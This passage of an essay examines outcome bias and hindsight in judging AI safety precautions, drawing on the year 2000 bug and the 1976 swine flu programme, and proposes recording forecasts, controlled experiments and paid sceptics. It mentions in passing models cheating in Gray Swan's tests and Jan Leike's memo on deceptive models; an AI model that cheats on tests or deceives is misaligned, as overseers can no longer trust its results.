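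The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was 0.75 points even among the few dozen people who said the outcome should not count. The replication used a single story. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the study doesn't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

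Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Judging by outcomes is a mistake only when the judge already has that information. In their experiments with money gambles, people also thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly. Someone judging alignment grants could make the same error by thinking less of them because a rival charity happened to do unusually well.

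People also misremember how likely an event seemed. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it would have seemed to people who did not. This casts some doubt on the swine flu figures. The experts gave their range of 2% to 20% in interviews after the pandemic had not arrived, and some may have remembered being more doubtful than they had been.

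### What to write down now

The simplest remedy is to record forecasts before anyone knows the answer. Evan Hubinger's 2024 estimates for three dangers in training are useful for this reason. A forecast of catastrophe alone is of little use to a later judge, because by then there will probably have been no catastrophe. Forecasters should also predict smaller events that would happen sooner, as Gartner did for 1999. They could estimate how many serious faults the audits of next year's models will miss, or how often a model will cheat if its developer leaves out a particular kind of training. Funders should also write down their reasons and their answer to Alexander's question about what would make them change course.

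Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence about what would have happened without a safety measure. Researchers can train two copies of a small model, one with the measure and one without, and compare them on tests that neither has seen. If the copies behave equally well, the measure was probably unnecessary for that model. Such comparisons are most reliable for small models in closed environments, and they can't settle whether the measure would matter for a system that people no longer understand. Nobody should release a dangerous system without safeguards just to get that evidence.

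For the most capable systems, the best available comparison may be between developers who took different amounts of care. The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests showed that developers already differ a good deal. If the careless ones also avoid disaster, people will argue about why, as they did about Italy, and someone needs to keep the records that would settle the argument.

| Why a careless developer might do as well | Year 2000 parallel | Record that would help |
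|---|---|---|
| Its systems were less capable | Countries with few computers | Results of capability tests at the time |
| It copied other developers' fixes | Late starters who used earlier work | Which methods, data and models it took from others |
| It was more careful than it seemed | Large companies in Italy | Independent audits |
| It had failures that nobody heard about | Firms that quietly fixed faults | Compulsory incident reports |

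Even with complete records, a handful of developers is a small sample, and a failure at one could harm everybody.

Quiggin also suggests giving someone the job of disagreeing, as the Catholic Church did when it appointed an official to argue against proposed saints. A large funder could pay a sceptic to publish a case each year that its alignment grants are unnecessary. This would cost very little, and anyone judging the grants later would have the best arguments from the time instead of whatever people chose to remember.

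### When a warning seems to have been wrong

If David Dalrymple is right that AI has a 5–8% chance of causing human extinction, then it very probably won't. That outcome would be no evidence that the warnings were mistaken, though many people will say they were false. Someone who warns of ten independent dangers, and correctly gives each a 10% probability, has a 35% chance of seeing none of them happen.

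The swine flu programme damaged the CDC's credibility. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency reporters trusted, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. When the government asked Congress for a permanent flu programme in 1978, some members scoffed at a plan from the people who had "brought us swine flu".

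This evidence comes mostly from interviews in and around Washington. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, and the new health secretary backed the permanent programme despite the fiasco. But the people who lost confidence included doctors, journalists and members of Congress, whose help the agency would need in a real emergency. The year 2000 warnings also left doubts. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63% thought the problem had been mostly hype.

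Staying silent to protect a reputation would be worse if the danger is real. It is better to give the odds and say in advance that most likely nothing terrible will happen. Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to estimate the probability of a pandemic. An estimate might not have changed the decision, since the health secretary thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the chance had been only 2% or 5%, but it would have made the CDC easier to defend afterwards. It also helps to admit a failed prediction quickly, as Jan Leike did with his worried memo about deceptive models.

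A warning also puts more credibility at risk when people give up more because of it. A foundation can fund alignment research for years without asking anything of the public, and if the work proves unnecessary, few people outside the field will feel misled. Campaigners for a long halt to AI development ask everyone to wait longer for new medicines and higher incomes. If they win and the danger later looks small, people may be slow to believe the next warning. Campaigners can reduce that risk by asking now for preparations that take a long time, such as developing ways to verify a halt, and by saying what evidence would justify the halt itself.
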